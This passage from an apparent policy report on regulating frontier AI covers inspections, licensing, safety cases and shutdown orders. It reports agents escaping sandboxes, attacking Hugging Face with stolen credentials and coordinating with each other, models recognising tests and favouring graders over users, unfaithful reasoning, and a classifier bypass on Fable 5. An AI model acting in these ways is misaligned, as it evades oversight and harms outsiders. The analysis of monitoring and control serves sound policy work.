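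The NRC generally moves inspectors after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, generally rotates the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years. Large banks can have far more on-site examiners than nuclear plants have inspectors. In 2012, according to the New York Times, about 70 OCC staff and 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase.

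Neither system is foolproof. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. By the time workers found the hole in March 2002, only a steel liner less than half an inch thick was holding in the pressure. NRC inspectors had known about acid deposits but had not recognised how serious they were. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given the agency inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

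At JPMorgan, the examiners were in the wrong place. In 2012 the bank's chief investment office lost more than $6 billion on complex bets, most of them made by traders in London. Regulators had more than a hundred people inside the bank but none in that office. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left data about the losing portfolio out of its reports to the OCC.

An AI authority could repeat both mistakes. Its inspectors might see agents leaving notes for one another and take them for a harmless glitch, or they might study the models on sale while the risk grew in a research team's training run. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people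 could still follow a few high-risk training runs closely, provided they choose the runs themselves and can change their selection without asking permission.

The most important difference is that the NRC has the legal power to fine a plant that obstructs an inspector, or to order it to shut down. METR can complain publicly if Anthropic shuts it out, but it cannot make the company restore its access. An authority could employ embedded inspectors itself, or it could give private evaluators official status and require them to report serious dangers to it, regardless of their contract with the developer.

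### When a system recognises a test

NRC rules also forbid plants from announcing an inspector's arrival, because people behave better when they know someone is watching. But an AI system may recognise a test without help from the company, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

A predictable test can mislead a regulator. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where one car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can learn to recognise tests during training even if nobody intends it to.

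In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research searched models' written reasoning for signs that the models thought they were being evaluated. In one training experiment at OpenAI, the rate of such signs rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that believing they were being tested made models take fewer covert actions. The method counts only suspicions that a model writes down, so the true rates may have been higher.

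Later models have made testing harder. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In February 2026, Apollo Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested in early trials that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The two results come from different tests and do not establish a trend, but the second shows that this awareness can already prevent a skilled evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research also reports joint work with OpenAI in which models, as training went on, increasingly favoured what a grader would reward over what users had asked for.

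Suppose a model breaks its limits in 1% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, the authority will measure a rate of 0.8%, close to the true rate. If it recognises 95% of them, the authority will measure 0.05%, one-twentieth of the true rate. Real models are not this consistent, but a low failure rate means little unless the authority also knows how often the model recognised the test.

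Evaluators have often dealt with this by reading the model's written reasoning, as METR did after the July attack. But OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring. Written reasoning was never complete evidence. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had relied on one.

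Written reasoning is still worth collecting, because an agent's plan to break its limits would be valuable evidence. But an authority should not conclude that a model is harmless just because its reasoning contains nothing alarming.

### Evidence an authority could rely on

The nearest equivalent to measuring exhaust on the road is to examine what models do in ordinary work, especially at the developer, where staff use the newest ones. An authority could require the company to keep records of this work and let inspectors sample them at random. Real use also provides the many runs needed to detect rare failures. If an agent breaks its limits once in 10,000 runs, inspectors need to examine about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A big developer's daily work may include that many runs, which few purpose-built tests do.

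Evidence from real use can include customers' private data and employees' messages, so inspectors would need strict limits on what they keep. It is also available only after the model has begun acting, so it is a poor substitute for testing before the first use. And a model may behave well in use simply because nobody has yet given it a task in which misbehaviour would help.

An authority would therefore want methods that fail for different reasons. Two monitoring tools that read a model's written reasoning will miss the same things. A network log kept by another company, a study of the model's internal workings and an interview with an engineer are much less likely to be wrong in the same way. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is an attempt to study a model's internal workings, though nobody has shown that such methods can reliably detect a model's intentions. The authority should also test the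 monitors, as METR has begun to do at OpenAI, by checking whether they detect planted examples of bad behaviour.

Inspectors should give the least weight to the model's own account. Asking a system why it acted can suggest where to look, but an inspector has to check the answer against records that the system could not have changed. Inspectors should be similarly cautious about AI tools that help them read transcripts. METR had to rely on one of the models it was investigating, but an authority with more time and its own computers could use a model from a different developer. But models trained on similar material may miss the same things, so people would still need to read some of the transcripts in full.

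## Approval before training or use, and who does the testing

Inspectors mostly find problems in systems that already exist. An authority could act earlier if the law required developers to get its permission before training a model, using it internally, or releasing it to customers.

### Where permission could be required

Most proposals regulate AI models from the point of release. Under Hawley's bill, nobody could "deploy" an advanced model, which includes publishing its weights, unless the developer had taken part in the Energy Department's testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. This is a weaker requirement than having to pass the tests. The superintelligence bill would require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409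 gives officials early access to new models but no power to refuse a release.

A rule that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's research model when it attacked Hugging Face. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the law has to cover development and testing too, because the summer's incidents happened during those stages. A requirement to get approval before internal use would have helped in July only if "use" included tests. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how dangerous its models were, so an authority would have had to approve the sandbox before anyone knew the results.

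If developers needed permission before training, the authority could step in early enough to deal with problems like the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May, but it would have no model to test yet. Developers can forecast a model's general performance from smaller models, but they are much worse at forecasting particular abilities. Permission would therefore depend mainly on precautions, such as how well the company protects the weights and what the model can access during training. The authority could then test the model at agreed points during the run.

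| Proposal | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | No | No | Outside tests; an agency could block the model |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Risk assessment; an agency could block the run | Risk assessment; an agency could block use; waiting period before the model helps build a successor | Tests; an agency could block the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced development until a new department has rules | Covered by the same pause | Federal approval |
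| Hawley's bill (S. 2938) | No | No | Developer must take part in testing |

### Amodei's principles

Dario Amodei's proposals became much stricter during 2026. In June he proposed that outside organisations test models for four kinds of risk, and that an agency be able to block or withdraw dangerous ones. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects aircraft before they enter service.

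On 30 November he extended the idea to models that are never released. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would run mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls this "something close to a license to train" and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

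An agency would decide what to block by setting capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. For example, it might require a model that can break into a well-defended network to run only in an environment that outside experts have tried and failed to escape. Only developers without such an environment would have to stop and build one.

In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for research on making models more capable. Parekh reports that he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. A compute limit would slow careful and careless companies equally, but it would be easier to enforce because officials can count chips more reliably than they can measure a model's abilities.

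The most serious objection to his plan rests on that difficulty of measurement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

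How damaging this is depends on who carries the burden of proof. Uncertainty leads to approval if the agency must show that a model is dangerous, and to refusal if the developer must show that it is safe enough. Westover and Sheffield are probably right in the first case. Amodei's standard of "unacceptable risk" could be used with either rule, so a bill based on it would have to specify which one applies.

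Anthropic's lobbying also raises doubts about how much of this it would support in a bill. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI points out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm from it was imminent, whereas Amodei's thresholds would apply well before that point. Amodei now promises to make passing his principles one of his top priorities.

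Anthropic voluntarily postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It freed staff to work on security, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This is the company's own count and doesn't show how many of the problems were serious, but it suggests that a developer can use a pause before training to do useful work.

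### Limits on AI that builds AI

Amodei's most novel proposal is a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. The agency could extend the wait, and work on safety and security would probably be exempt, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control, and says people would use the time to study the model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period itself.

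The wait would have a modest effect on today's pace of research. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and the developer keeps using the old model during the wait. In 90 days, the developer does work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so the next model arrives 45 days later. Under the same assumption, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays its next model by a week. The delays would probably be shorter at present, because one upgrade probably doesn't speed up research that much.

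The wait would matter much more if AI did nearly all the work. A model that could build its successor in a week could produce 52 generations a year. A 90-day wait would reduce this to fewer than four, and a 14-day wait to about 17. The proposal therefore mainly protects against a sudden acceleration that has not yet happened. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic partly supports him, since four generations a year is close to the current pace and each generation could be a bigger jump than the last.

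A developer could also get around the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the one before, or by describing work as safety research when it also speeds up training. An authority would need to see the company's internal records to know what each model had been working on.

Casar wants to ban the practice. He said the superintelligence bill would "immediately halt" the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate. A ban avoids arguments about the right number of days, but lawmakers would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, with people directing the work. The November report to Newsom is more cautious. It would allow limits in California but doesn't settle what they should be.

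OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay hours after Amodei's. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that they propose no waiting period, no enforcement and no role for government.

### A pause until the rules exist

Amodei's plan would let development continue unless an agency blocks it. The superintelligence bill would instead stop advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has, in the words of Sanders and Casar, "established clear rules and model review processes".

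A new department for AI could take years to write its rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law passed. An AI department might move faster because the whole industry would be waiting, but it would also have to develop tests that do not yet exist.

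Sanders and Casar's approach is easier to defend if the next generation of models could cause a catastrophe, because a regulator that started work afterwards would be too late to prevent it. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A compromise would let developers continue with existing models while the department was being set up, and require interim approval only for training runs much larger than any before.

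### How an approval would work

The developer would first submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. The method suits AI because the developer has to identify the dangers of its own design and show how it controls them, so the regulator does not have to write detailed rules for every design.

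The authority's staff or a licensed auditor would then repeat the most important tests and look for dangers that the developer had left out. Approval would normally come with conditions, such as a limit on how many agents can run at once, and would expire if the developer changed the system substantially. If the authority refused approval, it would give written reasons, and the developer could fix the problem and reapply or appeal to a court. The model would have to stay off during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could run a refused model simply by appealing.

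Congress would also have to decide what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Under automatic approval, an understaffed authority will let through models that nobody has examined, but automatic refusal would let officials block a model without explaining why. The default could reasonably be approval for a small, isolated experiment and refusal for a model with wide access to the internet.

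The wording of the law is especially important in the United States because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute, a research group, advises Congress to give any AI agency explicit authority to interpret its statute. Without that authority, a developer whose application was rejected could ask a judge to decide independently what "unacceptable risk" means.

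A formal procedure would still improve on what happened in June, when the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI and lifted the restrictions within weeks through informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider such regulation by the president less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Amodei wants a defined process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secretive decisions.

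### A safety case for an agent with network access

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model inside the company as a coding agent that fixes bugs in the training software. The agent needs network access to the company's code and to an internal store of software packages, but it should never reach the internet. The company expects it to carry out 20,000 tasks a day. The developer has to show that its precautions would contain a capable agent. Developers used to argue instead that their models were not capable of serious harm, but that argument no longer works for models that can break into dozens of production servers.

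The company must first show that the agent cannot escape its environment. It might hire security experts who spend a month trying to get out and fail. This is useful evidence, but a more capable agent may find a route the experts missed. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package store they were supposed to use.

The developer must also show that the agent rarely tries to escape. If the agent makes no attempts in 3,000 test tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000 tasks. At 20,000 tasks a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 20 attempts a day. This estimate holds only if the agent behaves the same way at work as in tests, which it may not do if it can recognise a test.

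The company then tests its monitor by planting 300 escape attempts, and the monitor catches 285, or 95%. At that rate, it would miss one of the 20 attempts each day. To show that it would miss no more than one a year, the company would need about 1.1 million clean test tasks instead of 3,000. Real attempts may also be harder to catch than planted ones, and they may not be independent, since an agent that finds a gap could tell the others, as OpenAI's agents did. The monitor also helps only if someone acts on its alerts.

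Finally, the developer must show that it can quickly stop every copy of the agent. This is the easiest claim to prove, because the authority can order an unannounced drill and time it. The authority can also check the developer's list of running models against records from the developer's data centres, which might have revealed the version OpenAI overlooked in July.

The authority should refuse this application, but it could approve a smaller version. With 200 tasks a day, the same evidence would imply at most one attempt every five days and one missed attempt every 100 days. Also preventing the agent from writing to any storage that other agents read would make it hard for one successful agent to help the others. The company could then collect evidence from real work and apply to expand.

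Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A developer whose earlier models caused no disaster might likewise assume that its next model is safe. The authority should therefore employ people whose job is to look for flaws in the safety case.

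### What medicines approval can teach

US drug law once had the same gap that AI laws triggered by release have now. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but they could give experimental drugs to doctors without telling the agency. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide because she doubted the evidence. The company applying to sell it had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors as part of a supposed trial, and some of their patients had children with severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress responded by bringing drug trials under FDA supervision and requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked.

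A company must apply before it first gives a new drug to people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. The first phase usually involves 20 to 100 people, the second up to several hundred, and the third up to about 3,000. The burden of proof stays with the company throughout, so the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is harmful. An AI authority could copy these stages by letting a model move from an isolated test to a small internal project, then to selected customers, and finally to general release. Each stage would produce evidence for the next while limiting the damage if something went wrong.

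The FDA's record also shows how hard it is to withdraw a product after approval. In 2011 the agency gave provisional approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial published in 2019 found that it did not work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, but the manufacturer objected and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. Approvals for AI models that expire after a set period would avoid part of this problem, because developers would have to justify approval again to keep their models running.

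In other respects, AI is a poor fit for the FDA's methods. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's power depends on controlling entry to a clear market, whereas the boundary of the AI market is hard to identify. If it included every company that develops AI for its own use, it would include Walmart. An AI model is also less fixed than a tablet, which has the same ingredients for every patient. The developer can update the model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new tools. The FDA has faced a similar problem with AI in medical devices, and it now lets manufacturers get approval in advance for a described range of changes. An AI authority could do the same for small updates, but describing in advance everything that customers might connect to a general-purpose agent would be much harder.

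Tests of AI agents also have no agreed endpoint, the result that a trial measures. A trial of a blood pressure drug measures blood pressure, but researchers have no comparable measure of whether people would keep control of an agent. The FDA also weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for the same patients, who have agreed to take it, whereas Hugging Face got no benefit from OpenAI's test and never agreed to it. An AI authority would therefore have to give more weight to harm to outsiders, and it could not use drug-style trials to measure the risk of something that should never happen.

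### Licensed auditors

Government staff could do the testing at either stage, but few agencies have enough experts, so many proposals rely on licensed auditors. These are private organisations that the state authorises to test models or check developers. Some laws call them independent verification organisations.

California has moved furthest. In September, Newsom accelerated laws that create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them, according to CalMatters. AB 1405 proposed the register. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. The bill originally had the Attorney General authorise private bodies to certify developers, who could then use certification as a defence in some lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Amodei now argues that compliance with safety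 law should not protect a company from liability.

Illinois' SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act also rely on outside auditors. Rep. Obernolte's earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, included a federal definition of independent verification organisations, according to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

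An audit is only as strict as the standard it applies. Mowshowitz doubts that the law could describe a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed the document it wrote for the state, the company can pass easily by writing a vague one. The authority should therefore set the minimum tests itself and leave the auditors to carry them out.

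Licensing does not remove the auditors' conflict of interest either. METR's Rif Saurous told California senators that auditors face "soft pressure" because they want AI companies "to continue to work with us". METR depends mainly on donations, so this pressure comes less from fees than from the need for access, which a developer may deny to an auditor that has embarrassed it.

The November report suggests that California consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that was no longer independent or competent. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports assigning auditors. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles, when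 59% actually did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assigning auditors would be enough on its own. Measuring chimney smoke is also much simpler than testing a model. A state that assigned AI auditors would have few qualified organisations to choose from, and it would have to guarantee the auditors access, because otherwise a developer could punish a critical auditor by withholding records.

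Assigning testers, rather than letting companies choose their own, has been politically difficult. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments whose sellers were paying them. After the crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign the agencies. Congress replaced the board with a study in the final law, and sellers still choose which agencies rate their investments.

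Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a third arrangement, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers and is funded by them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Such a body could pay salaries high enough to attract experts. But a handful of companies would provide nearly all of its money. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm dominates it.

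### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA, Amodei's original model, delegates much of its work to the companies it regulates. Since 2009 it has let a unit of Boeing employees approve many parts of the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, this unit had about 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised it.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

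A House committee found in 2020 that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve each representative individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

Delegation does not always fail. American airlines went more than nine years, from February 2009 to April 2018, without a passenger dying in an accident, and the FAA delegated certification work throughout. But aviation had decades of accident investigations and detailed standards for the employees doing that work to apply. AI developers have neither, so letting their staff certify their own models is more dangerous. Outside auditors are more independent, but they could still miss a change like the one to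 MCAS if a developer made a model more powerful after the main tests. Any approval should therefore require the developer to report such changes before using the new version.

### The case against prior approval

Delay is a strong argument against requiring approval. Amodei called his company's six-week postponement "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his account, only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds a year. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. A review that long could use up the whole American lead. A 30-day review of the riskiest uses, begun during training, would cause far less delay, but only if the authority had enough staff to meet its deadline.

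Critics also expect the largest companies to benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, responded to Amodei's essay by arguing that if the rules cover only developers with large legal teams, those developers will write the rules and keep others out. Hot Air quotes another critic who says that sample legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. Most small companies would be exempt if the sample legislation also keeps the revenue and research-spending tests from Anthropic's June framework. Otherwise, the critic is right that companies far from the frontier would bear the cost of approval.

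Secrecy is harder to avoid because a safety case for an agent describes the weaknesses in a company's defences. The authority could not publish all of it, so outsiders would have to trust a decision they could not fully check. The FDA generally kept its refusal letters confidential until 2025, when it began publishing them in bulk. An AI authority could publish its reasons from the start, along with the tests it used and the questions they left open, and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

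Officials might also refuse permission for political reasons. Le Pogam criticises Amodei for writing at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. A standard as broad as "unacceptable risk" would let a president punish a company that had criticised him, and the model might be out of date by the time a court overruled the decision. Published thresholds, written reasons and a deadline of a few weeks for courts to rule would make this harder. The standard would also let a president who opposed regulation approve every model, and competitors or the public could challenge those approvals only if the law gave them the right to sue.

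## Orders to slow or shut down a system

An authority that finds a danger in a model already in use needs the power to restrict the model or shut it down. In the largest American use of such a power so far, a Commerce Department order on 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide.

### The June 2026 directive

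Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got past the classifiers with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

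Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling an exporter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to control chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. This one took effect immediately and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either of two Anthropic models in any country. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone, including Americans.

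Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the department did not publish it. The fullest account of the letter's legal basis is the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

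Both grounds stretched the existing rules. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

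Anthropic also disputed the evidence. It found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted Fable 5 back on sale, and the tests do not show what else the technique might have unlocked. But Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national security finding to counter them.

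Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted American organisations that used Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign employees. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which government researchers tested. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

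### What a proper procedure would have supplied

The June order shows that a government can stop a widely used AI model within hours, at least when one company controls access to it and is willing to obey. Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), so officials used export law, which made them address a worry about cyberattacks with a rule about nationality. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and the order would have stopped him only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

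A law written for the purpose would have let officials choose a measure that fitted the danger. They could have ordered Anthropic to block the Amazon technique, or to stop Fable 5 from answering any cybersecurity question until it had done so, without affecting customers who used the model to draft contracts or analyse sales.

The law would also have required a written finding that Anthropic could respond to, and a statement of what the company had to do to get its models back. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other companies' models were likely to have the same weakness. The last point matters because, if Anthropic's tests were right, the order left the same capability available from its competitors and gave customers a reason to switch to them.

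Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". But a careful process takes time, and if the Amazon technique had been as dangerous as officials feared, each day of delay would have helped attackers. Emergency laws usually let officials act first and require them to justify the order soon afterwards.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

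The AI Kill Switch Act, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill, contains the most detailed American procedure for stopping an AI system. The U.S. House of Representatives text starts with a duty to prepare. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would make rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running a model to produce answers or actions
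- cut off all users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The list does not mention training, so an order to halt a training run would have to count as an order to shut the system down.

Homeland Security must also "consider" requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures, such as slowing a model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These would be the most useful tools in a case like June's. But the department only has to consider them, and if it decided against them, officials would have few options in an emergency except blunt measures.

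Officials can issue an order after a "covered incident", which includes unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitor, and loss of control also count, even if no harm results. In Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors describe a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill as written would also cover an agent that hid one trivial action from a monitor. A low threshold is sensible because concealment may be the only warning officials get, but it makes the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident especially important.

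The bill would probably not have authorised the June directive. People had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody reported that the model had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. Congress would need a separate trigger if it wanted the same officials to deal with dangerous misuse.

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a system sends out about its own activity), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials must verify compliance themselves through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work, and report to Congress. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators but also leaves a copy of a dangerous model in existence,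 so the rules should specify who may have access to it.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, and it does not require officials to review an order again after refusing to reconsider it.

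### What defiance would cost

A company could face a fine of up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's ordinary rules, for example by reporting an incident late, and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. Homeland Security would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing either fine.

Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. The maximum fine would take about 11% of the company's daily revenue, which is about $178 million at that rate. A company that only just met the act's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would earn about $1.4 million a day, and the same fine would be almost 15 times that. The penalty is therefore weakest against the companies with the highest revenue, which are the most likely to have the most dangerous models.

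A penalty of $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year. If a model brought in more profit than that, a company that cared only about money would do better to keep it running and pay. In practice, the company would have other reasons to obey. The Secretary can ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that ignored a judge's order would be in contempt of court. Customers and insurers might also leave. But these pressures take time to work, so they are poorly suited to emergencies.

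A fine set as a percentage of revenue would scale better. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.95 billion for a company that takes in $65 billion, and the American fine would take 97 days to reach that amount. Congress could also set the daily fine at some multiple of what the system earns each day, so that the company could never profit from defying the order.

### California's proposal and the Stop Rogue AI Act

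Under the November report to Governor Newsom, California could act before an incident occurs, which is earlier than the federal Kill Switch Act would allow, but state officials would need compelling evidence of the danger. In some situations, that would be harder to establish than the federal case, because the Act lets the Secretary "determine" that an incident has occurred and sets no standard of evidence. The report's requirement to use the least restrictive measure is also stricter than the Act's requirement to use a proportionate one.

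California's order would stay in force while the developer appealed. The federal bill provides for this only during requests to the Secretary. It does not address court appeals, in which judges can normally suspend an agency's order while they hear the case. To do so, a judge would have to decide within days whether a model was safe enough to run, relying on little more than the two sides' experts. Congress could reasonably keep the order in force during a court appeal if it also gave the court a short deadline.

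The Stop Rogue AI Act's guidelines for tracking and identifying agents on networks could help someone work out where to send an order to stop, though they would not give anyone the power to issue one. If OpenAI's agents had carried reliable identification, Hugging Face could have telephoned the company on 11 July. But those agents used stolen credentials, and agents that steal credentials may also remove their identification. Identification standards would work better if services refused important requests from agents without valid identification.

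### Four questions about any stop

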